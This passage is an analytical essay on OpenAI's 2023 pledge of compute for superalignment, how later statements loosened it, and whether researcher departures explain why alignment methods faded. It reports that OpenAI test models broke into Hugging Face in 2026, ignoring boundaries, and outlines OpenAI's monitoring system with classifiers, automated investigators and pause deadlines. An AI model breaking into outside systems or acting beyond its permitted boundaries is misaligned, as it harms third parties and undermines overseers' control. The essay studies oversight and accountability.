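Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a letter to US lawmakers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety-related research over multiple years". Kwon still referred to resources that OpenAI had already secured, and he maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than a single team. Altman put it more loosely in a post on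 X, reproduced by NDTV, writing that OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

| Statement | Base | Schedule | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, with the new team as the main bet |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | None | Research on AI safety |
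| Kwon's reply | Resources already secured | Several years | Safety work across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | None | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon had a point about the team, because OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But it expected them to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which the same announcement distinguished from the safety of current models. OpenAI changed the promise's meaning when it extended it to all safety work, and it did so after closing the team that most people thought would get the compute.

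The change also makes the promise nearly impossible to test. Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. OpenAI reported that its safe-completions training for GPT-5 did both, and the company could count all, half or none of that training as safety work. RLHF raises the same problem on a larger scale.

OpenAI's later statements give no figure that would settle the matter. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2026 that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". That August, he told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, according to an interview quoted on Mowshowitz's site, thezvi. He did not say how much, or what share alignment research had been getting before.

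Brockman was no more exact a few weeks later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, its first run of that size, and that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". He also said that OpenAI had assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, so the company evidently can publish a share when it wants to.

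Waiting makes a pledge of a fixed amount easier to meet. If capacity doubled every year, OpenAI would have 800 units in the fourth year of the pledge and could deliver all 20 units with 2.5 percent of that year's compute. If OpenAI promised only a fixed total, and that total covers every kind of safety work, it may well have kept the promise by now without planning to. Compute delivered that late would not have helped the researchers who were asking for chips in 2024.

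### The other 20 percent

A figure of 20 percent appeared again in August 2026, this time as an estimate of the compute needed for monitoring. In July, OpenAI models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI responded by expanding the monitoring of its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it.

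The system first uses small classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they detect something suspicious, automated investigators use more compute to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity.

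OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all other inference with tools as well. (The classifiers also bear on the earlier grade for interpretability. Reading a model's internals, in this simple form, was already at level 4 at OpenAI in August 2026, though this is not evidence that the company uses sparse autoencoders.)

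Some commentators confused the two 20 percent figures. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote "superalignment achieved", presumably as a joke. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported the overhead correctly, then described it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" devoted to policing other networks. A fifth is too high. Monitoring would add 20 units of compute to every 100 units of inference, so even a cluster that did nothing except monitored inference would use a sixth of its compute (20 of 120 units) for monitoring. In practice the share would be smaller still, because a cluster also does work that the estimate leaves out, such as adjusting a model's parameters after each round of reinforcement learning.

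The 2023 pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by a fixed date. The overhead is a ratio to whatever OpenAI happens to be monitoring, so it grows and shrinks with that work:

Monitoring compute ≈ 0.2 × monitored inference compute

In the invented figures for the fourth year, monitoring 100 units of inference would take 20 units of compute, or 2.5 percent of the company's 800. Monitoring 400 units would take 80, or 10 percent. The actual share is unknown. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company did not say how much of its total compute it was monitoring. OpenAI also warned that the compute needed for monitoring varied substantially between workloads.

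The pledge also had a different purpose from monitoring. It was meant to support research into methods that nobody had yet, and the researchers would have decided what to try. Monitoring continually uses compute to apply existing methods, including reading chains of thought, to models that OpenAI is training anyway. It can reveal that a model is misbehaving, but it won't by itself produce a better way to align the next one.

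OpenAI could still count monitoring toward the pledge. In the 2023 announcement, it expected contributions "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment", and monitoring is arguably a method that OpenAI has scaled up. This interpretation is strained, but the wording doesn't exclude it. In the example with 100 units of monitored inference, the monitoring overhead alone would equal the entire pledge on its least generous reading.

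The overhead is in one respect more believable than the pledge was. OpenAI described the work it covers and announced it alongside delays to its own training, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. A company spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. The expense also has an obvious commercial purpose, since a lab whose models break into other companies' systems faces legal and security problems. Long-term alignment research has no comparable pressure behind it, so an advance promise matters more there.

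### No comparable promise elsewhere

None of the main receiving labs is publicly known to have made a measurable pledge of this kind. According to The Next Web, days before OpenAI's announcement in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Such a report can describe safeguards in detail without including how much compute alignment researchers get. Anthropic has published the cost of individual projects, such as the $18,000 it spent on the agents that worked on weak-to-strong generalization, but these figures don't show what share of the company's resources the projects used.

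Safe Superintelligence could say that all its compute goes towards safety, because building a safe superintelligence is its only stated aim. Outsiders couldn't learn from this how the company divides its chips between making a system capable and making it safe. Thinking Machines, where Schulman went after Anthropic, has made no known commitment either.

OpenAI is the only one of these labs known to have made a compute pledge, so it is the only one outsiders can accuse of breaking one. Leike's team at Anthropic may or may not have a far larger share of its company's compute than his team had at OpenAI, and a vague assurance from Anthropic would be no better evidence than OpenAI's was.

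### What a checkable pledge would need

Most of the gaps in the 2023 pledge would have been easy to close.

| Term | OpenAI's wording in 2023 | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | A recorded number of chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of the chips |
| Schedule | "Over the next four years" | A minimum for every quarter |
| Recipient | "This effort", and superintelligence alignment | Named teams and projects, with a rule for work that also improves products |
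| Hardware | Not stated | The same mix of old and new chips that other researchers get |
| Extra requests | Not stated | A named executive who decides, and a record of each refusal |
| Reporting | None | Quarterly figures confirmed by an outside assessor |

The quarterly minimum is probably the most important of these. It prevents a lab from putting off the whole obligation until the final year, when the original researchers may have left. It would also have fit OpenAI's existing practice of setting compute budgets by the quarter.

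A lab might object that publishing its chip-hours would reveal its capacity to competitors. An assessor could instead check the records in private and publish only the percentage. A lab could also assign chips to a safety team that has no use for them and claim to have kept its pledge. Counting only the compute the team uses would prevent that, but would penalise a lab whose researchers needed less. The fairest arrangement may be to count what the team could have used on request, publish actual use next to it, and let the team carry unused compute into the next quarter.

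OpenAI already has the beginnings of a way to check such a promise. In November 2026 it began embedded assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and set out protocols for their work on its premises. The protocols cover the scope of each assessment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, and they provide for discussions with employees. Those discussions would be useful here, because Kahn's sources knew about the shortage but were afraid to discuss it openly. Compute budgets are not among the assessors' announced subjects, so OpenAI would have to add them.

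If OpenAI had promised in July 2023 to give superintelligence alignment at least 5 percent of its compute every quarter, on chips of average quality, the first quarterly report would have shown a shortfall in October, while Sutskever was still on the board and could argue about it. This assumes that the *New Yorker*'s figures already applied that autumn and that other teams weren't making up the difference.

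## Whether the departures explain the outcomes

Weak-to-strong generalization and prover-verifier games disappeared from OpenAI's public work soon after many of their authors resigned in 2024. It is natural to blame the resignations, but both methods might have faded anyway. The claim that a departure caused a method's decline has four premises:

1. The method depended on its champion for people, compute and use inside OpenAI.
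2. The champion left.
3. OpenAI then studied or used the method less.
4. Nothing else explains the decline.

Together they imply that OpenAI would have done more with the method if the champion had stayed. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the available tests compare methods, labs and dates.

### Testing the premises

Weak-to-strong generalization most clearly lost its champions, with Leike, Sutskever and Burns all gone by August 2024. Prover-verifier games lost Leike and Kirchner. It is hard to say who championed process supervision, but the most likely candidates, Cobbe and Lightman, are not known to have left.

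Not every method declined. OpenAI still used RLHF routinely in March 2026, and the idea behind CriticGPT went from a trial in 2024 to routine use in 2025. Maja Trębacz, who had helped build CriticGPT, stayed and took automated checking further. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a second AI agent that approves or denies an action when Codex would otherwise have to ask its user for permission. This method differs from CriticGPT because an agent makes the decision instead of a person, but it shows what a researcher who stays can go on to build.

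Some methods did fade, but it is uncertain whether they began to fade before or after their champions left. The weak-to-strong team ran its published experiments in 2023, and OpenAI has published none from 2024, so the work may have slowed before Leike resigned in May. The departures are a more plausible explanation for prover-verifier games, since OpenAI published that paper in July 2024 and nothing more on the method afterwards.

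The premise that a method depends on its champion is the weakest one if taken as a general rule. Leike co-wrote the main OpenAI papers on RLHF, weak-to-strong generalization, process supervision, CriticGPT and prover-verifier games. Two of these five methods were in routine use after he left, so his departure was not enough to end a method.

OpenAI also kept the team's overall goal after Leike and Sutskever left. Pachocki lists three priorities for the company, and the first includes building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". Leike and Sutskever had proposed something very similar in 2023. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but holds back because automated alignment research and AI self-improvement are more urgent. However, an automated researcher would also speed up the development of more capable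 models, so OpenAI had a reason to keep this goal whoever argued for it.

### Six methods in a two-by-two table

The rows below compare the methods by the departures of the people who led each project, or of the first-listed author where a paper names no leads.

| | Method continued at OpenAI | Method faded at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the work left | RLHF | Weak-to-strong generalization, prover-verifier games |
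| No known departure among the leaders | Critic models, interpretability | Process supervision |

Two of the three methods in the top row faded, compared with one of the three in the bottom row. The difference is in the direction the causal claim predicts, but chance could easily produce it. If three of the six methods had faded at random, at least two of them would have landed in the top row half the time:

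(9 + 1) / 20 = 0.5

Of the 20 ways to pick three methods out of six, nine put exactly two in the top row and one puts all three there.

The result also depends on how the borderline cases are classified. At least half of the process supervision paper's authors left, so a rule based on all authors would move that method to the top row, with the methods whose champions left. All three faded methods would then be in that row, which would happen by chance one time in five. Interpretability continued at OpenAI only in the broad sense of reading a model's internal activity. If only sparse autoencoders counted, it would move to the faded column, because there is no public sign that OpenAI still uses them. Two of three methods would then have faded in each row, leaving no difference between the rows.

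The six cases are also not independent, since they come from one company, most had Leike as a champion, and several lost the same team in the same week. They can still rule out simple generalisations, because RLHF outlasted the people who led it and process supervision faded even though its leaders apparently stayed. But they aren't enough to measure how much a departure usually matters.

### Rival explanations

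The arrival of reasoning models explains what happened to process supervision better than anyone's resignation does. According to Pachocki, OpenAI got its first decisive results with these models and became interested in chain-of-thought monitoring in mid-2023, nearly a year before Leike and Sutskever resigned. If he is right, the company already had its reason for not rewarding a model's private reasoning when Leike, Sutskever and Schulman all worked there.

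If this explanation is right, other labs should also have turned away from step rewards, regardless of who had left those labs. DeepSeek did so by January 2025, for its own technical reasons. The main weakness is that Pachocki was writing three years later, as an executive defending the policy. A research plan from 2023 would be better evidence of what OpenAI believed at the time.

Reasoning models explain the decline of weak-to-strong generalization less well. Training on answers that a computer can check reduces the immediate need to learn from unreliable labels. But Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, so the problem the method was meant to address remains. Anthropic, which had hired two of the method's developers, Leike and Kirchner, also trains reasoning models, yet it returned to the method in 2026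 in work they co-wrote. OpenAI published nothing more on it after they left. This contrast is the best evidence that the departures mattered, although the two companies differ in many other ways.

Another possibility is that the method was not ready for production. If so, we would expect it to stay out of commercial models even at a lab where its champions worked. This happened at Anthropic, where the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no clear gain. The champions' presence may therefore explain why a lab keeps studying the method and tries it on a real model, but it has not been enough to get the method into routine use.

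However, readiness does not clearly separate the other methods that continued from those that did not. Judging by the results reported at publication, RLHF, critic models and process supervision all promised better performance, and two of the three continued. Weak-to-strong generalization, prover-verifier games and interpretability offered no comparable gain, and one of the three continued. The table of departures shows the same two-to-one split. Process supervision looked very useful in 2023, so the explanation that OpenAI kept the useful methods relies on hindsight.

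People may also have left partly because their work was already losing support. The team was short of compute before anyone resigned, and Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership for some time. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". The resignations could still have made the decline worse, since a struggling project needs its main advocate even more than a healthy one does.

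Internal records could show whether work on weak-to-strong generalization declined before the departures. If the number of people and the amount of compute assigned to it were already falling in early 2024, the decline came first. If both held steady until May and then dropped, the departures or the closing of the team would be the more likely cause. It would be harder to tell which of those two was responsible, because they happened within days of each other. CriticGPT still led to a product after the same team closed, so closing the team was not enough by itself to end a method.

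Finally, OpenAI may have continued the work without publishing it. Kokotajlo said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish, so a small project on weak supervision could have gone unreported. But OpenAI has since described its reward models, code reviewer and monitoring in some detail on its alignment blog, and weak-to-strong generalization was already public. Loss of interest therefore seems a more likely explanation than secrecy for the lack of further publications.

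### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Sudden deaths allow a more reliable test of a departure's effects than resignations do. A scientist who dies unexpectedly did not leave because support for the work was falling, so economists can worry less about reverse causation.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. The data covered 5,267 scientist-coauthor pairs. The economists matched these coauthors with similar ones whose eminent collaborators were still alive, and compared how each group's output changed.

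The coauthors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 percent after the star's death and did not recover. The fall was gradual and became statistically clear only after three to four years. It was steeper, at 12.2 percent, for the coauthors whose research topics were closest to the star's. Output fell no more for those who had worked at the same institution as the star than for the rest.

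Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether stars had mattered because they secured resources for their coauthors. Coauthors lost no more when the star had recently sat on a federal grant panel, or had collaborated with people who had. The researchers concluded that the coauthors were mainly missing a source of ideas. This is some evidence against the view that champions contribute mainly by winning people and compute. But a grant panel is a poor proxy for an AI lab's budget meeting, where one influential person can speak for a whole team.

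*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to a star's subject after the star died. It covered 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some after a long illness. A computer program used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the articles closest to each star's recent papers, and the study treated each such group as a small subfield. It compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

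After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer articles in the star's subfields, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Within five years, the second group's extra articles made up for the whole decline. Most people in this group came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions, usually without building on the star's papers, and their additional articles were especially likely to be highly cited.

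The two studies differ in their samples and measures, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. But together they suggest that many collaborators turn to other subjects instead of just doing less research.

### What happens when a firm hires an inventor

Other research covers the effect on the hiring firm. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2011) asked whether firms use an inventor's earlier patents more after hiring that inventor. They measured use by how often the firm's new patents cited the earlier ones, and estimated that hiring raised this rate by 219 percent.

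A 2010 version of the study, with a slightly lower estimate of 202 percent, gives more of the underlying figures. Before the move, the future employer cited each of the inventor's patents 0.0140 times a year on average. Afterwards the rate was 0.0396. For similar patents by inventors who had not moved, the rate rose from 0.0051 to 0.0061. Subtracting that background change gives the rise associated with hiring:

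(0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246 citations a year

This is about 176 percent of the original 0.0140. The 202 percent estimate comes from a fuller model that also accounts for differences between individual patents, their age and the calendar year.

Singh and Agrawal attributed about 46 percent of the increase to recruits citing their own earlier patents, 22 percent to people who had worked with them on other patents, and 32 percent to the rest of the firm. The recruits' share was still more than a third eight years after the move, so their ideas spread slowly through the new firm. Because firms choose whom to hire, Singh and Agrawal cautioned that a firm might have started using some of these ideas at that point anyway.

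A firm can also benefit from losing employees. *Should auld acquaintance be forgot?* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite a company's patents after it hired their former employees.

### Comparing the studies with OpenAI and Anthropic

None of these economists studied AI labs, but their findings suggest what each lab might have experienced.

| Finding | What it predicts here | What happened |
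|---|---|---|
| Coauthors' output falls slightly, over several years | OpenAI's remaining authors gradually produce less | Weak-to-strong generalization disappeared from OpenAI's new research at once |
| Collaborators write less on the star's subject, and newcomers bring other ideas | OpenAI's remaining authors change subject, and other methods take over | Baker worked on chain-of-thought monitoring and Gao on interpretability, while OpenAI adopted new alignment methods |
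| Recruits account for almost half of a new employer's extra use of their ideas | Anthropic takes up the method, largely through former OpenAI staff | Leike and Kirchner co-wrote Anthropic's weak-to-strong study |
| Firms learn from the companies that hired their staff | OpenAI draws on Anthropic's later work | No known case for these methods |

The clearest mismatch is the speed of the decline at OpenAI, where a method vanished within months rather than gradually losing a few percent. University scientists keep their laboratories and grants when a collaborator dies and can continue with the same subject if they want to, whereas OpenAI's managers could reassign the remaining researchers immediately. The closing of the team, or a change in priorities that had already begun, probably explains the abrupt stop better than the loss of Leike's or Burns's ideas.

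The prediction for Anthropic holds up better. Its researchers used the 2023 method as a baseline for their AI agents to beat, as Anthropic's graph of the agents' progress shows. The recruits were therefore building on their own earlier work, though not alone.

Anthropic has shown no comparable interest in prover-verifier games, although Leike and Kirchner developed those too. This is unsurprising given the patent figures. Hiring an inventor roughly triples citations to a typical earlier patent, but only to 0.0396 a year, or about one every 25 years.

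The analogy with scientists' deaths is weak in several respects. OpenAI's researchers can still read the new work Leike publishes at Anthropic, whereas a scientist's death ends their research. The people who left OpenAI also chose when to go and where to work next, which raises a problem of reverse causation that the studies of deaths largely avoid. Finally, those studies examine the loss of a single star, while OpenAI lost many researchers in a few months.

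Access may be the most important difference. A biologist can start working on a dead colleague's subject, but outsiders can't use OpenAI's unreleased models. Azoulay and colleagues warned that insiders may be more likely to take over in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, and that the study's results might not apply to industrial research. Both warnings fit an AI lab. Patents are also an imperfect comparison, because a company can use a training method for years without publishing anything that cites it.

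### How departures could help

The departures plausibly did some good. People who leave can take a method to a new lab while the old one keeps using it, and their exit may make room for better ideas.

RLHF comes closest to the first outcome, because OpenAI kept developing it after Christiano and Amodei left, and RLHF and related methods later became central across the industry. Weak-to-strong generalization has so far mostly moved from one lab to another rather than spread widely.

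OpenAI developed new safety methods after the resignations. That December, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presented a method that teaches a model the text of written safety rules and trains it to reason about them explicitly before answering. OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models, so it was part of the company's products within seven months of Leike's exit.

It is much less clear that the departures made room for deliberative alignment. In the study of 452 scientists, newcomers were most likely to enter a field after the death of an especially eminent scientist, whose presence had apparently discouraged them. The Superalignment team had only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, by its members' account, and was in no position to keep others out of the field. Deliberative alignment also relies on a model's ability to reason in writing, which OpenAI had been working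 on since 2023. The method might well have appeared at the same time if Leike had stayed.

It is also unclear whether the newer methods are better. Pachocki writes that rewarding aligned behaviour during reinforcement learning can work very well in the average case, but can be brittle in situations the training did not cover. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents did not try to manipulate people, but they ignored other boundaries that their training should also have taught them. Pachocki treats this as a failure of generalization, a subject the Superalignment team had set out to study. Weak-to-strong generalization might not have prevented the attack, though, because it specifically addresses unreliable supervision.

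Even in biology, where a dead scientist's subject gained from newcomers, Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers published no more in total than before. Their articles on that subject therefore displaced work they would have done elsewhere. The economists declined to say whether science as a whole was better off.

OpenAI may still benefit from research it no longer funds. If it ever returns to weak-to-strong generalization, it can start from Anthropic's published results, including the disappointing trial on Sonnet 4.
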